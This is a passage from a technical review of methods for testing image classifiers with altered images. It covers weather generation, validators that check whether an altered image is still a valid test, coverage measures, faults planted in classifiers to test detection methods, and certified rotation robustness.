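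The training requires pictures of both conditions, but not of the same road. Zhang and colleagues took sunny frames from Udacity's recordings. For heavy snow and hard rain, they took 1,000 frames from one YouTube video per condition and removed frames with windscreen wipers by hand. Because each set came from one video, the networks may have learned features of its camera and road along with the weather. The evidence that the generated images are realistic is a visual comparison with frames from the videos.

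They then counted how often three steering networks changed their answer by more than a set angle.

| Network | Snow, over 10° | Snow, over 40° | Rain, over 10° | Rain, over 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 11,635 | 10,239 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Chauffeur | 4,839 | 653 | 710 | 71 |
| Rwightman | 334 | 14 | 656 | 0 |

Autumn's result for rain looks suspicious, because every change of more than 10 degrees was also a change of more than 40. Autumn first calculates how things move from one frame to the next, but DeepRoad alters each frame separately, so flicker between the altered frames could have caused the errors. If so, the doubt that Zhang and colleagues raised about DeepTest also applies to some of their own results.

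In their earlier work on manifolds, Yuan and colleagues consider weather effects learned from photographs more realistic than filters. They also note that the method needs photographs from both conditions and fails when the two sets differ strongly in geometry, as street views and aerial views would. Image generators trained on very large photograph collections have since learned many kinds of weather, so someone testing a road classifier doesn't need to collect snowy photographs. These generators help less with conditions that hardly anyone has photographed, such as a new type of sensor fault.

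### From conditions of use to allowed changes

Engineers of automated vehicles write down the conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. They call these conditions the operational design domain. A tester can use them to decide which changes to apply and how strongly. Suppose the documents for a driving system contain the conditions in the first column, and its camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels:

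| Condition | Change | Allowed range |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility of at least 200 m | fog | b up to 0.015 per metre |
| Car leans by up to 3° in bends, camera mounted to within 1° | rotation | up to 4° either way |
| Turns of up to 20° per second, exposure of 1/100 s | sideways motion blur | line up to 3.5 pixels long |

Under these conditions, only the smallest of DeepTest's ten rotations and the two lightest of Foggy Cityscapes' five fog densities would be fair tests. Stronger changes can still show how much margin the system has, but failures on them don't breach its specification.

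The requirement format of Hu and colleagues suits this purpose. Each requirement specifies a change, a range for its parameters, and which outputs should stay the same or change with the image. Hu and colleagues group the causes of change into light sources, the medium between object and camera, the objects themselves, and the camera, which testers can use as a checklist for the conditions of use. They base their ranges on human perception, so the limits can differ from those set by the conditions of use. A person may recognise a nearby car in fog with 50 metres' visibility, although the system in the example isn't meant to drive in it.

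Testers cannot always translate conditions into numbers. For example, "light rain" has no agreed setting in a rain filter. A general photo-sorting app may have no stated conditions, so its testers have to infer them from users' pictures.

### Faults of a tissue slide

A classifier that detects cancer in tissue needs to be tested with different changes. Laboratories cut the tissue into thin slices and usually stain them with one dye that colours cell nuclei blue-purple and another that colours most of the rest pink. Stain strength varies between laboratories and batches, so it is an obvious thing to test.

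A brightness filter imitates this variation badly because subtracting a constant from every pixel turns bare glass grey. Each layer of dye lets through a fixed fraction of the light that reaches it, so doubling the dye squares that fraction. A spot that let through 50% of the light now lets through 25%, a paler spot drops from 90% to 81%, and bare glass stays at 100%. The tester has to apply this rule to each colour separately, because a dye absorbs some colours more than others. Where a slice has folded over, light passes through two layers, so squaring the fraction inside a narrow strip roughly imitates a fold. Other typical faults are air bubbles, pen marks and areas that are out of focus because the tissue isn't flat.

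The affine transformations that are safe for slide images differ from those that are safe for digits. Rotating or mirroring a slide image does not change the diagnosis, but enlarging it may, because pathologists treat unusually large nuclei as one sign of cancer. Slide scanners work at known magnifications, so scaling an image by 1.5 makes a nucleus 8 micrometres wide look 12 micrometres wide. Scaling a digit by the same amount does not change which digit it is.

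### Do blur and brightness apply everywhere?

Blur and brightness changes seem to avoid most of these problems. Almost any camera can be out of focus or badly exposed, and small changes in blur or brightness rarely alter what a picture shows. Researchers often treat them as suitable for any kind of image. *Meta Pseudo Labels* removes rotations for house numbers but keeps brightness, contrast and sharpness changes for all its datasets. Yuan and colleagues applied blur, brightness and contrast changes to MNIST, but not weather filters.

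In some domains, brightening or blurring a whole image can change its correct label or hide the detail that determines it. In an image from a thermal camera, the pixel value represents a temperature. If one level stands for 0.1 °C, adding 15 levels turns a healthy 37.0 °C into a fever of 38.5 °C. For a program that rejects out-of-focus photographs, blur determines the label. In factory inspection, even a modest blur can hide the hairline crack that determines the label. Such changes can also be unrealistic. A flatbed scanner has its own lamp and a fixed focus, so a page lying flat on the glass seldom comes out dark or blurred.

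The objection therefore holds for mild changes to photographs from ordinary cameras, which cover a large part of image classification. Even there, the tester needs to know the domain to choose the direction and size of the change. DeepTest's brightness and contrast settings only raised pixel values, and the highest contrast setting turned every value above 85 pure white. No setting darkened the road, although a car is far more likely to be driven at dusk than in a scene three times as bright.

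## Checking that an altered image is still a valid test

A tester who makes 50 altered copies of each of 1,000 seeds has 50,000 images, too many to inspect by eye. Many testing tools therefore include a validator, an automatic check that accepts or rejects each image. The simplest validators compare pixel values, and the most elaborate run the image through a second neural network.

### Limits on changed pixels

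Xie, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *DeepHunter*, use one of the simplest checks. Their tool counts the pixels that differ from a reference picture (L₀) and finds the largest difference in any pixel (L∞). An altered image passes if

L₀ < α × number of pixels, or L∞ < β × 255

A later comparison used α = 0.02 and β = 0.2. With these settings, an image passes if fewer than 2% of its pixels change, by any amount, or if every change is smaller than 51 levels.

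Both parts of this rule accept some images whose original label is no longer correct. In a 224 × 224 image, 2% is about 1,000 pixels, enough for a 31 × 31 black square that hides a distant pedestrian. If an object with a pixel value of 130 stands in front of a background of 170, setting every pixel to 150 removes the object without changing any pixel by more than 20. The rule also rejects some valid images. Brightening a whole photograph by 60 levels exceeds both limits but usually leaves the content easy to recognise.

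Limits on pixel change do not work when the image is shifted. In a checkerboard whose squares are single pixels, alternately 0 and 255, a one-pixel shift that continues the pattern at the border flips every pixel. The mean squared error is then 255² = 65,025, the largest possible value, yet the board looks the same. Replacing the board with uniform mid-grey erases the pattern but gives an error of only about 16,256.

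Xie and colleagues avoid this problem by exempting affine transformations from the check. DeepHunter applies at most one to each image, because several in a row are more likely to make the image meaningless. It then measures any later pixel changes against the transformed image instead of the seed. Xie and colleagues assume that an affine transformation preserves the image's meaning within a range that someone has to choose, as Merlo and colleagues did by looking at sample images.

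### Similarity to the seed

Similarity measures try to compare pictures more as people do. The structural similarity index (SSIM) looks at the same small window in both pictures and computes

SSIM = (2mm′ + C₁)(2k + C₂) / ((m² + m′² + C₁)(v + v′ + C₂))

Here m and m′ are the mean pixel values in the two windows, v and v′ are the variances, and k is the covariance, which is high when the pixel values in both windows rise and fall together. The small constants C₁ and C₂, usually 6.5 and 58.5, keep the result stable in dark or plain areas. The software averages the result over all windows, and identical images score 1.

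SSIM can distinguish changes with the same mean squared error. The section on pixel-level changes gave four examples with an error of 625. In a textured area with a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 50, the brightness shift scores 0.98, the noise 0.89 and the halved contrast 0.80. In a nearly plain area with a standard deviation of 5, the noise scores only 0.15, which fits the fact that noise is easier to see on a plain surface.

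The average SSIM can stay high even when a black patch hides the only object in the picture. SSIM is close to 0 inside the patch, but the patch covers only 4% of the picture, so the average is still about 0.95, which is higher than the score for halved contrast. SSIM also fails on the checkerboard. The shifted pattern is the exact opposite of the original in every window, so the score is −0.996, almost the lowest possible.

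Visual information fidelity (VIF) estimates how much of the seed's visual information survives in the altered picture. It splits both pictures into bands of coarse and fine detail and treats each altered band as a rescaled copy of the original plus noise. For one band, a simplified formula is

VIF = log(1 + g²s²/(a² + n²)) / log(1 + s²/n²)

where s² is the variance of the seed's detail, g is the factor by which the change rescales it, a² is the variance of the added noise, and n² represents noise in the viewer's own eye. If s² is 15 times n², halving the contrast (g = 0.5) gives 0.56, and adding noise with a² = 4n² gives 0.50. Doubling the contrast gives 1.48, because VIF treats stronger detail as an improvement. The model describes noise, blur and contrast changes reasonably well, but it compares detail at matching positions and so doesn't suit shifts or rotations.

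Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) feeds two pictures to a trained image network and adds up the weighted squared differences between the network's responses at several layers. A low score means the pictures are similar. Its developers fitted the weights to people's judgments of which of two altered patches looked closer to an original. LPIPS depends less on exact pixel positions than SSIM does, but its network may have the same weaknesses as the classifier under test, especially if both were trained on the same photographs.

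All three measures compare the altered image with its seed, so they measure closeness to the seed rather than naturalness. A second photograph of the same street, taken an hour later with different cars and shadows, is natural but would score badly. An image with adversarial noise too faint to see scores almost perfectly, although no camera would produce it. Closeness doesn't guarantee that the seed's label still applies either, since erasing a hairline crack from a picture of a machine part can change the correct label but hardly affects any of the scores.

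### Comparing an image with the training data

Some validators check whether an image resembles the classifier's training data, without comparing it to the seed. DAIV and SelfOracle both do this with a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks trained together. The encoder reduces an image to a short list of means and variances, and the decoder rebuilds the image from values drawn with those means and variances. A VAE trained on the classifier's training images rebuilds similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. Both validators therefore score an image by how well the VAE rebuilds it, and the tester has to choose the score at which an image counts as invalid.

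*Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2021) presents DAIV, a tool that sets this threshold using a second dataset from outside the domain. The outside pictures must be the same size but show different things, such as cars if the classifier sorts animals. For each picture in both datasets, DAIV's decoder returns a mean and a spread for every pixel, from which the tool calculates the probability of reproducing the input. DAIV then tries a range of thresholds and keeps the one with the best F-measure, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which balances outside pictures accepted against good pictures rejected.

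The result can depend on the choice of outside dataset. Riccio and Tonella warn that a dataset too similar to the domain causes many false alarms. A very different dataset gives little guidance on where to separate valid images from invalid ones. If the domain is handwritten digits and the outside pictures show clothes, there may be a wide gap between the two sets of scores, and half-legible digits could fall anywhere in it.

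SelfOracle, designed for self-driving cars, sets its threshold using only the training images. It measures the VAE's error on each image and fits a Gamma distribution, a smooth curve with a long right tail, to these errors. The tester then picks an acceptable rate of false alarms. For a rate of 1%, the threshold is the error that leaves 1% of the area under the curve to its right, so the validator should reject about 1 in 100 ordinary images. The procedure doesn't control how many invalid images the validator accepts.

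Dola and colleagues used DAIV to check images from DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic, and it classed an average of 42% of the tests as invalid. That figure depends on the validator's accuracy, and Riccio and Tonella later found that automatic validators agreed with people on 78% of generated tests. The validators had trouble with datasets rich in visual detail and with simple images that people could read but that looked unlike the training data.

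As those readable but unusual images show, a basic problem with this approach is that a picture can be unlike the training data and still be a fair test. The white trailer against a bright sky in the Tesla example might well fail such a check, and the validator would then discard the kind of test the tester most needs.

### Limits measured on people

*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment on how much image change people tolerate, with about 2,000 participants on an online work platform. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a pattern of noise, and the participant answered "car" or "not car". Five people judged each picture, and nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. The ImageNet part covered eight kinds of change, with 1,000 pairs of original and altered pictures for each, and produced 80,000 answers.

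Hu and colleagues measured the strength of every change on one scale:

visual change = 1 − VIF

The researchers set the visual change score to 0 if visual information fidelity (VIF) was above 1 or if the change was invisible according to the visual signal-to-noise ratio (VSNR). They then sorted the image pairs by visual change, smoothed the results and used a statistical test to find where people's accuracy fell significantly below their accuracy on the originals. They also found a separate limit where people's answers began to differ from their answers on the originals, using the 5% of pairs with the smallest changes as the baseline.

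| Change | ImageNet, accuracy | ImageNet, same answer | CIFAR-10, accuracy | CIFAR-10, same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | – | – |
| Shifts in red, green and blue | 0.82 | 0.67 | – | – |
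| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | – | – |

(For brightness on ImageNet, the text of the paper gives 0.80 and 0.86 instead of the values in its table.)

A tester can use these limits as a validator by calculating the visual change in each new image and rejecting any that exceed the limit. The tester needs no new participants as long as the pictures come from the same source. When Hu and colleagues repeated the calculation with random 60% subsets of their pictures, the results stayed the same within the margin of error. The limits don't apply to other datasets, though. The limit for JPEG compression was 0.94 on ImageNet photographs but only 0.60 on the much smaller CIFAR-10 pictures.

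Most of the ImageNet limits are very high. The limit for defocus blur is a visual change of 0.98, which means the blur has removed 98% of the information by VIF's estimate. People could still answer because a blurred outline on a road is often enough to recognise a car. A classifier that has to name the make of the car needs much stricter limits, which would require a new experiment to find. The limits also describe average performance, so some pictures within the range may be unrecognisable.

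The measured ranges can also be used to check existing benchmarks. ImageNet-C's brightness changes go beyond what people tolerated, so people may also make some of the errors that classifiers make on its brightest pictures. Its noise, defocus blur and frost stop short of the human limit, which leaves part of the fair range untested. Hu and colleagues tested 13 classifiers within the human range, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. The shortfalls were often small. For example, ResNet50's accuracy in telling cars from other things fell from 99.53% to 99.08% when noise was added.

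In an earlier paper, Hu and colleagues used VSNR alone as a substitute for human judges. By this measure, Gaussian noise with a variance of up to 0.067 was invisible in one road photograph. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, this is a standard deviation of about 66 of 255 levels, which most people would notice at once. Anyone who calculates a limit this way should at least look briefly at the resulting picture.

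### Labelling only the uncertain images

HiL-TV, presented by Ghobari, Amini and colleagues in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025), compares each altered image with its original by 13 measures, including mean squared error, SSIM, VIF and the error of a VAE. Two of the others compare the responses of a trained network, as LPIPS does, though LPIPS itself is not included. A small classifier uses the 13 numbers to predict whether the altered image is valid, and a person judges the difficult cases.

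HiL-TV starts with a batch of pairs that people have labelled valid or invalid. The classifier learns from this batch and predicts labels for the rest. HiL-TV accepts a prediction if the classifier's confidence is above a chosen level, such as 95%. It then picks some of the remaining pairs at random for a person to label, retrains the classifier with the new labels and repeats until no pairs are left.

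Ghobari and colleagues tested it on two datasets. The first came from SmartInside AI, a company that looks for faults in power lines. The company had used an image generator to add rain, fog and snow to 847 photographs from South Korea. Two trained assessors checked the results, and the company's experts then checked whether defects such as cracked insulators were still visible. The second contained CIFAR-10 pictures from Hu and colleagues' experiment, with changes in brightness, contrast, frost and JPEG compression. An altered picture counted as valid if most people gave the same answer for it as for the original.

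The table shows the cheapest settings that reached 96% and 99% accuracy. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Dataset | Accuracy on all pairs | Pairs labelled by hand | Accuracy on the other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power lines, 6,493 pairs | 96.0% | 19.5% | 95% |
| Power lines, 6,493 pairs | 99.0% | 43.0% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10, 1,574 pairs | 96.0% | 48.8% | 92% |
| CIFAR-10, 1,574 pairs | 99.0% | 82.1% | 94% |

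The published accuracy includes the pairs labelled by hand. Ghobari and colleagues simulated the person by looking up the known labels, so the hand labels were always correct. On CIFAR-10, where 81% of all pairs were valid, accepting every unlabelled pair would have been right about 81% of the time, compared with 92% for HiL-TV at the setting that needed less hand labelling. The figures are also somewhat optimistic because they picked the best of 720 combinations of settings for each dataset after seeing the results, whereas a tester has to choose the settings in advance.

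With the same number of hand-made labels and no further questions to a person, the 13 measures together were on average 4.6% more accurate than VIF alone and 15% more accurate than the VAE alone. Asking a person about uncertain pairs added another 7.5%. Ghobari and colleagues suspect that the VAE did badly on the power-line pictures because they had not adapted its design to those pictures.

No single measure was reliable on both datasets. VIF correlated with validity at 0.70 on the power-line pictures but only 0.15 on CIFAR-10. SSIM's correlation dropped from 0.54 to 0.11, and the strongest correlation of any measure on CIFAR-10 was −0.28. A tester who chooses a measure because it worked in one domain could therefore get nearly useless results in another.

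### Scores from image generators

Modern image generators are trained on far more pictures than the VAEs in these validators, so they might be better at measuring how natural a picture looks. Fukiage (2026), in *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?*, tested 25 image and video generators, many of which learn to remove noise from pictures. To score a picture with such a model, Fukiage added noise to the picture, had the model predict the noise and measured the error. A small error suggests that the picture resembles the model's training data. For the image generators, Fukiage averaged the error over 100 stages of the noising process with 20 random draws each, which takes 2,000 predictions per picture.

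People rated the same pictures from 1 (very unnatural) to 5 (natural). The first set was made from 140 photographs of faces, and the altered versions had the eyes and mouth flipped upside down. Each face appeared both upright and inverted. The second set contained computer-generated scenes, with 288 altered versions in which shadows, reflections or the direction of light no longer matched. After excluding inconsistent participants, Fukiage had an average of about 36 ratings per face picture and 26 per scene picture.

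For each pair, Fukiage compared the rise in the model's error with the drop in the human rating. The correlations reached 0.84 for faces and 0.64 for scenes, higher than those of standard quality measures, including SSIM, VIF and LPIPS. But these were the best results among 25 generators, and a correlation of 0.64 accounts for only about 41% of the variation in the ratings.

The method worked because each altered image had almost the same content as its original. A generator's score for a single image depends mostly on the image's content and complexity. On a standard set of ordinary distortions, the scores did not track people's quality ratings across distortion types. Removing a shadow could improve the score while making the scene less natural. Blur removes detail that a model would have to predict, so a tester who ranked images by these scores might wrongly prefer blurred ones.

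Even if such a score matched human ratings perfectly, it would not test whether a camera could have taken the image. People often overlook physically impossible shadows and reflections, and a generator that did not detect them either would accept such images.

### Choosing a check for each change

| Change | Most suitable check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, darkening, lower contrast | VIF, with a limit measured on people for the same kind of picture | small details that decide the label |
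| Higher contrast, sharpening | a limit on the strength of the change, set by eye | areas clipped to pure black or white |
| Patch | the share of the object covered, if its outline is known | whether the visible part is enough to identify it |
| Shift, scaling, shear, rotation | a range based on the conditions of use | labels that depend on position or orientation |
| Blur | VIF, as for noise, or a limit on the kernel's width | fine texture that decides the label |

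Higher contrast and sharpening need a separate limit because they can push VIF above 1, which counts as no change on the scale used by Hu and colleagues. For affine transformations, none of the image-comparison scores can replace setting a sensible range. DAIV and SelfOracle can assess a rotated image without comparing it to the seed, but they check only whether it belongs to the domain, so an upside-down 6 may pass easily.

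A person therefore has to decide whether a label is still correct after an image is altered, and sometimes that person must be an expert. The trained assessors of the power-line pictures could spot distorted buildings and impossible snow, but they couldn't tell whether a cracked insulator still looked cracked. People are also an imperfect standard, since the two assessors disagreed on about 13% of the pictures. Ghobari and colleagues removed those pictures from the dataset, so the validator's accuracy on such borderline cases is unknown.

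Testers can estimate how often an automatic validator accepts invalid images by inspecting a random sample of the images it accepts. If all 300 images in a sample are valid, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the accepted images are invalid. Inspecting a random sample of the rejected images gives an estimate of how many valid images the validator wrongly rejects.

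## How much of the input space each family reaches

Even when every altered copy of a seed is valid, how much the copies can differ depends partly on how many values a tester can choose independently (the degrees of freedom). The table lists the degrees of freedom for a colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels, the size used in CIFAR-10. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, giving 3,072 values in total.

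| Change | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|
| Noise, chosen separately for every value | 3,072 |
| Brightness alone, or contrast alone | 1 |
| Rectangular patch in one colour | 7 (two for position, two for size, three for colour) |
| Any affine transformation | 6 |
| Rotation about the centre | 1 |
| Any 5 × 5 kernel, the same for all three colours | 25 |
| Gaussian blur | 1 |

Noise can move an image in every direction of the input space, but usually not far, because testers keep it faint. Suppose noise can change each pixel value by at most 8 levels, and neighbouring pixels in the seed image typically differ by 25. Shifting the image by one pixel then changes it about three times as much as the strongest permitted noise, although a shift has only two degrees of freedom.

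### The volume of a noise box

On a scale from 0 to 1, all possible pictures of this size form a cube with 3,072 dimensions and a volume of 1. Noise of at most 8/255 lets each value move within an interval 16/255 wide, or less if the value is close to 0 or 1. The noisy copies of one seed therefore fill a box with a volume of at most

(16/255)^3,072 ≈ 10^−3,694

The result is so small because it is the product of 3,072 factors of 0.063. The box still contains about 10^3,780 images, since each value can take 17 integer levels.

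Volume is a poor measure of how useful the tests are. Rotated copies of a seed lie along a curve, which has zero volume in the input space. The sets of all copies that affine transformations or 5 × 5 kernels can produce also have zero volume. By this measure, faint noise covers infinitely more of the space than rotation does, even though an image rotated by 20 degrees looks far more different from the seed.

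The measure also counts every array equally, so a method could reach a billion times more volume and add only static.

### How many ways real pictures vary

The intrinsic dimension of an image collection is the number of variables needed to describe how its pictures differ. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated it from the distances between pictures. In d dimensions, the number of neighbours within a distance r grows in proportion to r^d. When d is large, most neighbours are therefore almost equally far away. For one picture, the estimate is

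d = [(1/(k − 1)) Σ ln(Tₖ/Tⱼ)]⁻¹

where Tⱼ is the distance to the j-th nearest neighbour and the sum runs from j = 1 to k − 1. With k = 3, distances of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 give a dimension of about 2, and distances of 1.8, 1.9 and 2.0 give about 13. Pope and colleagues combined the estimates for many pictures by averaging their inverses.

Pope and colleagues estimated between 7 and 13 dimensions for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, whose pictures have 150,528 values each. The estimates depend on k, the number of nearest neighbours the method uses. To check the method, they generated pictures of basenji dogs by varying only ten of an image generator's inputs, and got estimates of around ten. For real photographs, the method assumes pictures are spread evenly within small neighbourhoods, which nobody can verify. They also acknowledge that the idea of a low-dimensional image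 manifold is controversial.

If the estimates are roughly right, independent pixel noise mostly moves an image off the manifold of natural images. Suppose the CIFAR-10 manifold has 26 dimensions and is nearly flat around the seed. Then, on average, only 26/3,072 of the noise's squared length, or 0.8%, lies along the manifold. Pope and colleagues relied on the same property when they added noise to real pictures to raise the dimension of a dataset.

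Mild affine, brightness and blur changes mostly turn one plausible photograph into another, but they cover few directions. An affine transformation, a brightness shift, a contrast change and a Gaussian blur together have nine degrees of freedom. Even if each degree of freedom matched a separate dimension of the manifold, 17 of the estimated 26 dimensions would remain uncovered. The lowest estimate for CIFAR-10 is 13 dimensions, which would leave only four uncovered, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

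### Pose, shape, background and viewpoint

The missing directions include many of the differences that people notice first. Given a photograph of a dog sitting on grass, none of the three families, at the strengths testers normally use, can make the dog stand up, give it longer ears, replace it with another breed, put snow under it or show it from behind. These changes require altering the dog's pixels differently from the background and filling in parts that the seed doesn't show. Affine transformations and filters apply the same rule across the whole image, and a patch can only cover something up.

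Unlimited pixel noise is an exception in theory, because it can turn the seed into any other image of the same dimensions. If the seed is a photograph of a sitting dog, a tester could subtract it from a photograph of a standing dog and add the difference to the seed as noise. But the tester would need the photograph of the standing dog to do this, and could use it as a test directly.

### Faults planted in a classifier

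Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021), in *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, investigated whether this gap hides real faults. They planted eight faults in trained ImageNet classifiers. Each fault made a classifier distinguish two classes by an irrelevant feature, such as telling palaces from castles by the weather. To plant the weather fault, they labelled photographs of palaces and castles "palace" if the sky was clear and "castle" if it was cloudy, then trained the classifier on them. Each fault's training set contained several hundred pictures. They then confirmed that the classifier had learned the fault by testing it on two more sets of pictures, one with the same bias and one with the opposite bias.

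The test method uses BigGAN, a neural network that generates an image from a class label and a list of random numbers. BigGAN has 18 layers, and the early ones mainly determine which objects appear and how they are arranged. The method generates, for example, an image of a palace that the classifier labels correctly, then gradually adjusts the outputs of the first six layers until the classifier labels it a castle with high confidence. A limit on the total adjustment is meant to keep the building a palace.

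Dunn and colleagues generated 200 tests for each faulty classifier, 100 in each direction. They compared every test with its starting picture and counted how often the irrelevant feature had visibly changed in the way that would reveal the fault. The first percentage is for tests that start from the first class.

| Classes | Irrelevant feature | From first class | From second class |
|---|---|---|---|
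| Wolf / husky | snow / grass | 68% | 36% |
| Palace / castle | clear / cloudy sky | 67% | 73% |
| Screen / monitor | switched on / off | 48% | 32% |
| Screwdriver / ballpoint pen | slopes down / up | 21% | 9% |
| Coffee mug / cup | handle on right / left | 15% | 16% |
| Alp / volcano | strong / weak colours | 94% | 88% |
| German shepherd / golden retriever | tongue in / out | 25% | 34% |
| Orange / lemon | leaves / no leaves | 69% | 11% |

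The method revealed every fault at least some of the time. Low rates can have causes other than a weak test method. For example, the generator rarely produces lemons surrounded by leaves, and a classifier may have learned a different feature that occurs alongside the planted one.

Dunn and colleagues argue that existing methods would detect 0% of the planted faults, but they did not run those methods on them. They reason that near-invisible pixel changes cannot alter a visible feature, and that fixed operations such as artificial fog change only the feature they were designed for. This reasoning is convincing for snow, clouds, tongues and leaves.

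The argument is less convincing for three of the other faults. Mirroring a picture, which is an affine transformation with a horizontal scale of −1, moves a mug's handle to the other side and reverses the slope of a screwdriver. Weakening the colours is a pixel-level change, and it alters the feature that separated alps from volcanoes. A tester who thought of these operations could probably have found the faults with a few lines of code, whereas using the generator doesn't require anyone to guess the feature in advance.

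The percentages also depend on the researchers' judgment of what had visibly changed. The paper's table has no rates for classifiers without a planted fault, so it's unclear how often the sky would have turned cloudy without the fault when an image was changed from "palace" to "castle".

Dunn and colleagues then tested EfficientNet-B4, one of the most accurate ImageNet classifiers at the time, without planting a fault. They easily obtained at least 200 failures for each pair of classes. In a sample of 1,000 starting pictures, every generated test differed from its starting picture by more than the usual limits for pixel changes (a Euclidean distance of 3, or a change of 16/255 in any value), so tools restricted to these limits could not have produced the same tests.

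Dunn and colleagues examined whether pixel-level and generator-made tests expose the same weaknesses by running both on two classifiers trained to resist harmful pixel changes. On tests originally aimed at EfficientNet, the classifiers got 56% and 53% of the pixel-level tests right, but only 27% and 24% of the generator-made ones. The gap was smaller on tests aimed at ResNet50, where they got 36% and 32% of the pixel-level tests right and 25% and 22% of the generator-made ones. This suggests that training against pixel changes leaves other weaknesses in place. Part of the gap may come from wrong labels, because people in an earlier experiment judged that only about 80% of the generated tests kept their class.

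### Measuring coverage with a learned map

The VAEs used in several validators can also be used to map the manifold and measure coverage. Their encoders turn each image into a short list of numbers, which is a point in the latent space. *Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers* (Byun, Vijayakumar and colleagues, 2020) shows a latent space with only two numbers for each digit image, in which digits of the same class form clusters and 4s that look like 9s lie among the 9s.

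Input Distribution Coverage (IDC) turns this map into a score. Dola (2023), in the doctoral thesis *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Deep Generative Models*, describes the method, which she developed with Matthew Dwyer and Mary Lou Soffa:

1. A filter rejects pictures that look unlike the training data.
2. The encoder converts each remaining picture into its list of numbers. IDC ignores any number that hardly varies between pictures.
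3. IDC rejects lists outside the region that contains 99.99% of the model's probability.
4. It divides the range of each number into 20 intervals of equal probability.
5. For every group of three numbers, it records which combinations of intervals occur. The score is the share of possible combinations that the test set contains.

One of Dola's VAEs describes an MNIST digit with six numbers, each with a range split into 20 intervals. There are 20 ways to choose three of the six numbers, and each choice has 8,000 combinations of intervals, for a total of 160,000 before IDC removes the impossible ones. Using all six numbers would give 64 million combinations, too many for any test set to cover.

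The full MNIST test set of 10,000 digits scores 59%. Each picture fills one of the 8,000 combinations for any three numbers, so even 10,000 pictures drawn at random from a perfectly matching model would cover only about 71%. The 59% score therefore doesn't mean that 41% of all kinds of digit are missing.

IDC is higher for more varied test sets. Dola tested it on dSprites, a set of simple shapes whose size, position and rotation are known exactly. A test set with two sizes of shape had an IDC of 61%. Adding about 12,000 pictures with a third size raised this to 71%, while adding about 221,000 pictures with the original two sizes raised it only to 63%. IDC was also much lower for MNIST digits that all lean the same way, at 36% for left-leaning digits and 33% for right-leaning ones. A shear can change a digit's slant, so affine transformations should be able to recover some of the missing coverage.

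Dola also measured how much coverage altered copies add to the test sets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. To each test set she added 1,000 images from DeepXplore, then 1,000 from each of DeepTest's seven simple changes, then 1,000 from DLFuzz. She left the brightness tests out of the results for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST because the filter had rejected most of them. Of the remaining 25 additions, 20 raised coverage by at least 1%.

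Altered copies therefore reach new combinations, but the experiment doesn't compare them with new photographs. In the idealised MNIST calculation, adding 1,000 new digits to the 10,000 would raise coverage by about 3.4 percentage points, so a gain of 1% is a low standard. Such a gain also doesn't measure coverage of features that the VAE failed to learn.

The choice of VAE strongly affects the IDC score. The four VAEs that Dola trained on CIFAR-10 used 11, 11, 25 and 63 numbers to describe the same pictures, and they gave different coverage for the same test sets. Coverage was highest with the VAEs whose latent spaces came closest to the assumed normal distribution. The choice of filter also matters, as three filters accepted between 1,628 and 1,845 of the same 2,000 altered CIFAR-10 pictures. Testers can therefore compare IDC scores only if they used the same VAE, filter and settings.

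*TEASMA* (2023), which presents a method for judging whether a test set is adequate, notes that IDC measures coverage only for images that follow the training distribution. A scene that the developers never photographed adds nothing to the score, even if it will occur in use.

Dola reports correlations of 0.99 to 1 between coverage and the number of misclassified images. This is weak evidence that coverage helps to find faults, because she built each test set by adding images to the previous one, so neither coverage nor the number of misclassified images could fall.

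### Proofs that cover every angle

Having few degrees of freedom also helps, because a tester can sometimes account for every setting. A 60-degree range of rotations contains only 600 steps of 0.1 degrees, so a computer can try them all, but six affine parameters with 600 steps each would require about 5 × 10^16 images. A grid can also miss failures between its steps, and only a proof can rule those out.

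Pixel values do not change linearly with the angle, so DeepG (2019) encloses each pixel's value between two straight lines. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) explains how DeepG finds these lines.

Suppose a pixel has the values 0.30, 0.36 and 0.38 after rotations of 0, 1 and 2 degrees. DeepG fits a line as close as possible to these samples without going above any of them, here 0.30 + 0.04t, where t is the angle in degrees. Between samples, the pixel's value could still fall below the line. DeepG therefore calculates a limit on how fast the gap between the pixel's value and the line can change, say 0.1 per degree. At 1 degree the gap is 0.02, and no angle in the range is more than 1 degree away, so the gap cannot fall below 0.02 − 0.1 = −0.08. Lowering the line by 0.08 makes it a guaranteed lower limit on the pixel's value over the whole range.

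Splitting the range gives a tighter limit. Every angle in the range is within half a degree of either 0.5 or 1.5 degrees. If the gap is 0.015 at both points, it can never fall below 0.015 − 0.05 = −0.035, so the line needs to drop by only 0.035. DeepG keeps splitting where the limit is worst, and finds an upper line in the same way.

A verification program then passes the bands for all pixels through the network and calculates the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible score for each other class. If the correct class's lowest score is above all the others' highest scores, the network is right at every angle in the range. If not, the result is inconclusive, because the bands also contain images that no rotation produces.

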